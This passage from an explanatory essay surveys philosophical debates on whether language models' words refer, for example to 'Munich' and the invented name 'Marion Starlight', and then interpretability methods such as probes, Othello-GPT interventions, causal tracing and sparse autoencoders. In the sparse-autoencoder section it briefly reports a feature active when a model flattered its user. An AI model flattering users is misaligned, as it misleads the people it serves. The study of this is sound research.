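Mandelkern and Linzen apply both ideas to language models. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads one sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his one substantive belief about "Peano" is true only of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

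A model that learned the name from the same sentence got it from the same community. The model received only strings of letters, but the history of those strings can determine what they refer to, even when someone who uses them knows nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, not on whether it has seen or touched anything. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

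They support this with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a text screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. This is a good argument that reference doesn't require perceiving the referent. But Izzy has a human mind, with intentions, so his case doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

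In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. He appeals to work on contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case rather than another. The history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, the similar liquid on Twin Earth, but it doesn't follow that it explains why the word refers to anything at all.

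Baggio and Murphy argue that causal chains suit only a narrow class of expressions, mainly proper names and words for natural kinds such as water. The chains for "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts instead of objects. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. These are good reasons not to generalise from "Munich" to a model's whole vocabulary, but they are not objections to the claim about "Munich".

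They also note that models process word-pieces, some of which can't have histories of their own. One version of GPT-4's software divides "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This problem seems less serious, because what matters is the word the model produces. A photocopier responds to ink and not to words, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, but it reliably reproduces the words on a page.

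Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection is that it is people who refer, by using words, and not the words themselves. They think we would obviously learn nothing about reference from a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, however fluent it was. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, since the trails have no history of referring to anything. They would then have to accept that two identical models could differ in what their words refer to, but the Twin Earth argument already implies something similar about people.

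Baggio and Murphy propose that a model's text can be about electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as if a person had written it. People could then check whether the text is true, even though the model can't refer to electrons. But if a model's sentence "Munich lies on the Isar" is about Munich and can be true or false of the city, there seems to be little left to ask about whether its words refer to anything.

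"Marion Starlight" is harder for a theory of causal chains to explain, because no chain of earlier uses connects that name to Robespierre. Kripke allowed that a speaker can introduce a name by describing a thing instead of pointing at it. The words in GPT-4's description, such as "French Revolution", do have chains of earlier uses that lead back to what they refer to. But somebody has to decide that the name will stand for whatever fits the description, and it is unclear who made that decision for "Marion Starlight".

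### Does the producer need intentions?

Kripke himself required each speaker in the chain to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If someone learns the name "Napoleon" from people who use it for the emperor and then gives it to her pet aardvark, her use refers to the aardvark because she no longer intends to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that a model's outputs are meaningless centres on intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and takes "bat" to mean a cricket bat, but most people would judge her statement false. So her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determines what "bat" means here. Even "Munich" is ambiguous, because there is also a town of that name in North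 Dakota. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and they think that only speakers' attitudes can determine which one it belongs to.

They don't require speakers to think about linguistic conventions, which small children can't do. It is enough that Sita says "bat" because of her concept of the animal and not her concept of the cricket bat. They argue that a model has nothing comparable, because it learns only which word-pieces are likely to follow others and represents "bat" by the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat.

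The claim about the vector is true only of the model's initial embedding. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models then repeatedly adjust each word's vector according to the words around it. The vector for "bat" can therefore be different after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. This doesn't prove that the model has two concepts, but it removes one of the main reasons for denying it.

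Anyone who thinks a language model's outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. They call the result *ersatz* meaning. This explains how a reader can learn from a chatbot that bats can fly. But it also implies, oddly, that when a chatbot writes "Munich is the capital of France", the sentence is false only within the reader's pretence.

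Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a thin intention, an implicit aim to use words as one's community does. They leave open whether models have this intention but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

Lederman and Mahowald develop their photocopier example to try to explain the meaning of a model's words without appealing to the model's intentions. They call the copy's meaning *derivative*, because it comes from what a person wrote. New sentences can also have derivative meaning. For example, a program might swap the name in a sentence somebody has written, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, since both the name and the structure of the sentence came from human text. A program that picks words at random also produces meaningful words, but it would form a sensible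 sentence only by accident. Language models resemble the name-swapping program, because they produce intelligible text as a result of learning from intelligible text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model would learn the same things from the same text even if its writers had meant something very different by it. But the same is true of Luke. If the sentence he read had come from people who used "Peano" as a name for Gödel, his thoughts might seem no different to him, but his word "Peano" would refer to Gödel. So the objection doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer unless it shows that Luke's fail to refer too.

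Derivative meaning explains "Munich" well but not "Marion Starlight", since no human text used that name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether somebody else's intention could supply the missing link:

- People who rate a model's answers during training have intentions. But models without such training can probably also produce invented names that seem to refer.
- Designers may intend whatever the model prints to count as language, much as a thermometer's maker intends any reading to count as a temperature. But then the same model would produce meaningless text if another team had built it only to measure the probability of sentences.
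- The user who wrote the prompt may intend the name to refer to whomever the text describes. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to produce the prompt.
- The reader may supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but it has to explain why a reader doesn't also give meaning to marks that the wind makes in sand.

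A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 itself intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. On this view, a falling apple has no desire to fall, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and makes better predictions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat successful uses of new names as evidence that models have intentions. They don't claim that interpretationism is true.

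One could test this explanation by asking GPT-4 how old Marion Starlight was at death, since Robespierre died at 36 and Saint-Just at 26, and then asking about other facts that distinguish the two men. Answers that consistently fit Robespierre would support the claim that GPT-4 had him in mind. If the answers switched between the two men, there would be little reason to attribute that intention to it.

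Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a system associates with it, a theory that doesn't require intentions. This could settle the case of Marion Starlight if most of the information behind the description came from texts about Robespierre. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model reporting the credit score of a man called Muhammad might then be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali, because he is the source of so much text. The theory could avoid this by counting only the information in use at the time, but it would then need an account of what puts information in use.

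### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for reference in the model's internal states. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could be about anything except through a human interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors in a language model, and call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, for which Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, gives short definitions. They can be applied to "Munich" as follows:

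- *Referential* grounding connects a representation of Munich to the city itself.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as a memory of walking through the streets.
- *Relational* grounding connects it to other linguistic representations, such as "Bavaria".
- *Communicative* grounding adjusts it through conversation until speakers have common ground.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it to a body of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia.

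Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations with one another, assume that representations already have content, or postpone the question. Cojocariu agrees on this point but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

One account of referential grounding combines causal and teleological theories of content. It requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training have favoured the state because it carries that information. Language models plausibly meet the first requirement, because people who live in the world wrote their training text, and what those people wrote about Munich depends partly on what Munich is like.

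The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next word seems to involve only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasise *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers about Munich, it has the function of carrying information about Munich.

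Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference, because models such as GPT-3 already wrote impressive text without it. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because a state's function depends on why training preserved it, not on how much of the model's skill came from each stage of training. In a post after the final version of their paper appeared in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the pieces' positions, because this helps it predict the next move.

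A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If they haven't heard that Jack sold Sparky, they will reward the answer that Jack owns him. Training might then favour states that carry information about the raters' opinions rather than about the dog's owner. This resembles the dispute over whether the frog's brain state represents food or small dark moving things, and theories of function differ on how to resolve it.

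In reply to the 2026 post, the reader Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour, and asked what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that there may be no difference in representation, since they don't claim that a system whose states refer must understand anything.

Their theory handles the invented name in a promising way. Training can't have selected any state for its connection with "Marion Starlight", but it may have selected a state that carries information about Robespierre. If that state led GPT-4 to write the description, the name would presumably refer to him and not to Saint-Just. Settling who the name refers to would then require evidence from inside the network.

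### A theory of language or a theory of mind?

Grindrod thinks this approach applies the wrong kind of theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from theories of how mental states get their content, but the question is whether a model's *words* are meaningful. He argues that theories of linguistic meaning are less demanding because anyone who uses a word can rely on an existing system.

Grindrod bases one version of this argument on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing itself and can add to this information, while *consumers* only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet they can all use it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. This would explain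 how their words can refer while still depending on people who have dealt with the things named, such as those who have been to Munich.

Evans also thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. Something else must then determine whether "Munich" refers to the city in Bavaria or the town in North Dakota. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later conversation can help settle what an earlier word referred to. This may work if the conversation continues, but it helps less if the model produces one sentence and stops.

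Grindrod's other version uses Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On this theory, people keep reproducing a word because it benefits both speakers and hearers, and this history of reproduction gives the word its function. The ants' trail has no such history. A model reproduces "Munich" because it has analysed where people use the word, and people use it there partly because of its function. The link between the word's function and its use is therefore less direct than when a person says "Munich" to tell a friend where to meet. Grindrod acknowledges that models achieve meaningful use in a "non-human way".

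Neither version works well for a new name like "Marion Starlight", because no naming practice existed for it and nobody had reproduced it before. If models are only consumers, GPT-4 couldn't have started the practice by itself, although a user who repeated the name while guessing whom it named might have.

Most of these writers didn't discuss Marion Starlight, so the last column of the table applies their theories to the case.

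| Position | What reference or meaning requires | "Munich" | "Marion Starlight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | An intention to communicate | No meaning of its own | No meaning of its own |
| Piantadosi and Hill | A role among other concepts | Has a meaning | Has a meaning, but its role doesn't settle which man |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Membership of a speech community, perhaps with a thin intention | May well refer to the city | Refers only if someone, or the model, introduced the name |
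| Baggio and Murphy | A person who uses the word to refer | About the city, but doesn't refer | Unclear, since the subject depends on whom a human author would have meant |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions, at least implicit ones | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Lederman and Mahowald | A suitable link to human text, or intentions of the model's own | Refers derivatively | Refers to Robespierre, perhaps because the model intends it to |
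| Cappelen and Dever | A dominant causal source | Refers to the city | Probably refers to Robespierre |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the world that training selected for | Refers after suitable training | Depends on the internal state that produced it |
| Grindrod | Use of an existing linguistic practice | Refers to the city | Doesn't refer until a practice exists |

The case that a model's word "Munich" inherits its reference seems stronger than the case that the word is meaningless. Inherited reference explains why a false sentence about the city is false, and the main objections to it either concern other kinds of words or would also count against Luke. An invented name can't inherit its reference this way, so it is a better test of whether a model has intentions or suitable internal states of its own.

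### Images, tools and action

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that learn only from text, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that also learns from photographs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images or a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model trained on photographs of Munich might still represent only patterns of pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands also wouldn't change what the model's words refer to if the model's own states stayed the same.

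They are more interested in systems whose training connects perception, action and success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training can preserve an internal state because it helped the robot pick up the right cup, regardless of how a human rated the result. This meets their second condition more directly than ratings do. A robot also has a location, so "here" has a plausible referent, which answers one of Baggio and Murphy's objections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably remain unconvinced, because the network still turns every input into vectors, and in their view it can't know what those vectors stand for.

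On Grindrod's account, perception might turn a model from a consumer into a producer. For example, a system that could recognise a square in Munich through a camera and report that a café there had closed would add information about the city that no person had written down.

Tools make less difference to reference than to accuracy. A chatbot that can consult a register of dog owners is more likely to find out that Mary now owns Sparky. But if "Sparky" didn't already refer to the dog, the search wouldn't show who owned him. Tools also make it harder to identify what does the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a component that plans the task or to the whole system over time.

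Holger Lyre treats grounding as a matter of degree along functional, social and causal dimensions. He finds that language models have at least basic grounding in all three and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense. Degrees suit understanding better than reference, since it is hard to see how a sentence could be 60% about Munich. But Lyre's view allows grounding to change over time. "Marion Starlight" had no social grounding when GPT-4 first printed it. Philosophers have since used the name in print for Robespierre, so a model trained on their articles could inherit that use.

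## How is the meaning of a neural network's internal representations found?

Researchers have two basic ways to find out what a network's internal activity stands for. They can look for patterns in that activity that accompany some property of the input, and they can change those patterns and see how the output changes. Both are methods of *interpretability*, the attempt to explain in human terms what AI systems are doing. They might one day show whether a state about Robespierre or one about Saint-Just led GPT-4 to write about "Marion Starlight".

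Machine-learning researchers often call any list of activations from one layer of a network a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more strictly and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
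- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher says this happened because BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation is correct only if BERT has states that carry information about parts of speech, uses them to judge grammar and, for this sentence, is in the state that normally indicates a verb. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that supporters of different theories of content can adapt, not as a complete definition.

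### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. The probe scores each answer by a weighted sum of the activations and turns the scores into probabilities, much as the Tensor Brain does with its labels.

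Suppose a network has only two units, and a researcher wants to distinguish text about animals from other text. Training gives the probe the row (1, −1) for "animal" and the row (−1, 1) for "other". If the activations are (2, 1), the scores are 1 and −1, and the probability of "animal" is 88%. If they are (1, 2), the probability is 12%. On a graph with one axis for each unit, the probe's boundary between the two kinds of text is a straight line. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so the boundary is a flat surface in a space with that many dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

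An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this makes probes directly relevant to informational theories of content, such as Dretske's. But the network may never use the information. The probe may also be detecting something that was already obvious in the input, rather than something the network computed. More complex probes can also learn to compute the property themselves.

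### A network that learned only from moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network trained only on sequences of symbols would form a representation of what produced them. They used Othello, where two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

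The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model whose "words" are the 60 squares that are empty at the start of a game, where players can place a disc. It never receives the rules, a picture of the board or any information about colours. Li and colleagues trained it to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before.

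The model hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% achieved on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with an extra layer of units had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on an untrained one. This difference shows that the nonlinear probe wasn't computing the board by itself. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

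To find out whether the network used this information, they intervened on its activations. They chose one square, such as a white disc on E6, and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. Each adjustment followed the formula:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The derivative shows which changes to the activations would increase L, so subtracting it reduces L. The researchers repeated this in several layers because otherwise later layers partly restored the original board.

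If the network used the board to choose moves, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the network's activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates moves from something like a board.

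### "Mine" and "theirs"

The claim that the representation was nonlinear depended on labelling the discs black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Accuracy rose from about 75% with the colour labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

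For example, suppose a network has two units. The first is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's.

| Whose turn | Disc | Activations | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | (1, 1) | Mine |
| Black's | White | (−1, 1) | Theirs |
| White's | White | (1, −1) | Mine |
| White's | Black | (−1, −1) | Theirs |

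A vertical line separates "mine" from "theirs", so a linear probe can classify every disc correctly. But no straight line separates black from white, because the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases are at the other two. Both pairs have the same midpoint, which can't be on both sides of the line. A nonlinear probe can find the colour by combining the two units, which is presumably why Li and colleagues needed one.

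The new categories also made interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations in each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction the probe learned. This method averaged 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the earlier, more complicated one. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

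The network's task is to predict the next legal move, and the same rule applies whichever colour is playing, so it matters which discs belong to the player about to move. A person watching the game would more naturally call the discs "black" and "white", since those labels don't switch with the turn. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. If researchers had used only linear probes for black and white, the results would have suggested that the network had hardly any representation of the board.

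A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, because the network may have a closely related one that the researcher has no reason to look for. A successful probe doesn't prove that the researcher has found the network's own category either, since the nonlinear probe for colour was almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description seems more natural because gravity depends on squared distance, although people usually think in terms of distance.

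"Mine" is also only a convenient translation, because Othello-GPT isn't a player and owns no discs. "Belongs to whoever moves next" would be more accurate, and "doesn't belong to whoever moved last" would usually apply to the same discs.

### What interventions leave open

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies support the view that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. Researchers have found a linear representation of the board even in a network with a single layer. But Nanda and colleagues found that this two-step account doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. It may be able to predict legal moves by a simpler method when few squares are empty. Altering the internal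 board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses more than one method.

This makes Harding's third criterion difficult to apply. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of a game, perhaps because the network misrepresents some discs or no longer needs an accurate board. In the intervention experiments, the network's state is clearly wrong about the real game and leads it to predict moves that are illegal there. This shows that the state can be wrong, but the researchers caused the error. A better test would be to find a mistake that the network makes by itself, correct the state and see whether the output improves. Harding proposes an intervention for this purpose, and another that removes the information to test whether the network uses it.

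*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a natural error. Suppose a network judges whether faces show the same expression, and its internal states almost always match the steps of a simple algorithm for the task. If two different expressions put the network in the state that normally means "same", and it answers wrongly as a result, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents the expressions.

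Philosophers disagree about whether Harding's third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes it harder to generalise about what a network represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the third criterion redundant for beliefs. It keeps requirements similar to Harding's first two and adds coherence and uniformity, which matter more for a belief than for a representation of a property such as being a noun.

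Testing whether a network's internal states can be wrong still seems worthwhile, because otherwise any useful correlation inside the network would count as a representation. But theories of content differ on what counts as an error. Harding notes that a state may be wrong because the part of the network that produces it has malfunctioned, or because the inputs have changed since training. Followers of Neander would usually count only a malfunction as misrepresentation, just as they hold that a frog snapping at a pellet has represented it correctly.

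Interventions can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common methods often push activations outside the range that normally occurs in the network. The network's behaviour with such activations may be a poor guide to how it works in ordinary use. They proposed a way to keep altered activations closer to natural ones.

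Researchers also commonly use an intervention called *causal tracing* to find where a network stores a fact. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers used it on a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. They then restored the original activations one part at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Some of the most important were in a middle layer. When the researchers changed that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

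This looks like a changed belief, but when given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An agent who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably make the connection in both directions. So an intervention can change an answer and some of its consequences without changing everything that a belief would normally affect.

The Othello network's activations may represent an actual board or only a complicated fact about the list of moves, since the list determines where every disc is. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that researchers who use probes don't always distinguish the world from the data. It proposes a definition of a world model that makes this distinction and relies on simple probes and interventions. The distinction makes little practical difference in Othello, but it matters more for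 "Jack owns Sparky", because the text may be out of date.

### How good is a good score?

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extended probing from a game board to real places in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from a language model's activations when it processed the place's name. The probes did well, which suggested that a model trained on text had formed something like a map.

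Part of the answer may be in the names themselves, though. A name with Spanish spelling is more likely to belong to a place in Spain or Latin America. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, an independent researcher's preprint, measures how much of a probe's score could come from such clues. The *floor* is the score that a classifier achieves using only simple features of the input, such as short sequences of letters. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the remaining range that a probe recovers is:

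share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For places around the world, predictions from letter sequences alone score 0.61, which is the floor. If the ceiling is 1, a perfect score, then a probe that scores 0.91 recovers (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the range above the floor. The published probes for world and US places recovered between 63% and 77%. This supports the original claim, because spelling can't explain most of what the probes found beyond the floor.

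The claim is much weaker for places within New York City. The floor there is 0.33, and the published scores were 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one. The probes may have detected little more than borough names and numbers in the text. Garg reached a similar conclusion about probes that predict a user's age, gender and education from a model's activations. A classifier given only the words of the conversations did about as well as the probes, because the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes.

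The method confirms the difference between the black/white and "mine"/"theirs" categories in Othello. A baseline based only on which player placed each disc, without any later changes of colour, classified about 80% of the squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%, so the network must also have tracked how discs changed colour.

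These floors depend on which simple features the researcher chooses, and a more thorough baseline might raise them. Garg also couldn't measure the ceiling for ordinary language models and set it to 1. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between cases.

### Orbits without the law

A network can also make excellent predictions without using the principle a scientist would use. Johannes Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits before Isaac Newton explained it by a force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's explanation.

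Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalises. They adapt a trained network to a new task using a small amount of data and examine how it extends what it has learned to new cases. A network that relied on Newton's laws should find it easy to learn about forces, because the gravitational force on a planet follows from the masses and the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

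The network that Vafa and colleagues studied predicted orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. It seemed to rely on rules that worked for particular tasks instead of one general principle. An orbit is a regular curve, so a network can continue it without calculating any force.

They also tested networks trained on Othello, and these tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal. Such a network may treat two different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. This is compatible with the earlier studies, because a network's activations can encode nearly the whole board, and its predictions can depend on that encoding, while its learning on a new task still follows the cruder category of legal moves. "Mine" and "theirs" may therefore describe how the network keeps track of discs without describing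 what it relies on when learning something new.

Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the same world model. Whether a network has found the underlying law therefore matters in practice as well as in philosophy.

### Features and their labels

A researcher who trains a probe must choose the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces a list of candidate features without being told what to look for. It is a second network that takes the activations of the first, rewrites them using a much larger set of features, and tries to reconstruct the original activations from only a few of those features. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes the calculation in three steps:

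1. An encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature values, a = E(h).
2. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0, which gives c = TopK(a).
3. A decoder uses the remaining values to reconstruct the activations, ĥ = D(c).

For example, suppose a network has two units, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The activations are (3, 0.5). If the encoder measures how far the activations point in each direction, the feature values are 3, 0.5 and −2.2. With k = 1, only the first feature remains, and the reconstruction is (3, 0), which is close to the original but loses the 0.5.

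Chalmers recounts that Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. This is evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge and that the model uses it. But other bridges could also activate the feature, and the researchers relied partly on Claude itself to judge what the features meant. Chalmers adds that some features may not be concepts. One was active when the model flattered its user, but an agent can flatter people without thinking about flattery.

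Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to do it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A model reads passages that activate a feature to different degrees and writes a short label describing what they have in common. It then uses only that label to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The closer the predictions are to the feature's actual activity, the higher the label's score.

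In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two different models each write labels for features and test the other's labels. The test includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one. These passages help detect labels that are too broad. For example, the label "animals" might distinguish a feature for dogs from one for benches, but not from one for cats.

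Recent studies have found several problems with labels:

- Labels can be too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that a public database, Neuronpedia, had labelled "third-person singular verbs". The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and text written to fit the old label didn't activate it.
- Evidence can be missing. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four features it had found most important for choosing training data. For three of them, the database had no examples of what activated them. For the fourth, the strongest examples were mostly spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which didn't clearly match the label.
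- Features can have arbitrary exceptions. *DECODE* (2026) discusses *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a concept, but another feature takes its place in some cases. A feature for dogs might be active for every dog except Sparky. A test of each feature by itself doesn't detect this, because both features look perfectly sensible.

A feature whose label describes meaning should still respond when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measures how often such features fail to respond to the same content in other words, languages or alphabets. Serbian is a good test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A feature that responded to only one would depend on spelling as well as meaning.

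Images allow a more direct check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the features of vision models with concepts that people had marked in pictures. They also made pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. Autoencoders with very many features could do worse on this test than those with a moderate number, so a longer list of features isn't necessarily easier to understand.

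*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that a feature's label is a hypothesis. The label "positive sentiment", for example, could mean that the feature predicts that a sentence is positive, that amplifying it makes the model write more positively, or that the model itself uses it to classify the sentence. Each claim needs a different test. The survey also discusses controls in which researchers replace parts of the autoencoder, or the network it analyses, with random versions. If features still seem meaningful in a random network, their apparent meaning isn't evidence of what a trained network has learned.

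### Does a network have one true set of features?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding the categories a network actually uses, including those they would not think of themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders several times on the same network and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs.

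Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. This resembles Egan's view that scientists choose a description of content to suit their purposes. But the result doesn't show that every feature is arbitrary. One autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs while another has separate ones for large and small dogs, and both could reflect real patterns in the network. Features that appear in every run are probably the best candidates for the network's own categories, though researchers would still need interventions to show that the network uses them.

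### From concepts to propositions

Even a perfect list of active concepts would leave out much of what an agent thinks. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He calls the search for concepts *conceptual interpretability* and argues for *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions. The attitude matters too, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has started, want one to start, or only be considering what would follow if one did.

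Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, or recording a system's most important attitudes as they change, as a long-term goal. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible if a system has infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who believes that Sparky is a dog arguably also believes that he is a dog or a cat, that he is a dog or a bench, and so on. The log could instead include only attitudes that are active at the time.

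Chalmers compares working out a network's attitudes with a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything that a network computes. They still lack an agreed theory for inferring its attitudes from those records.

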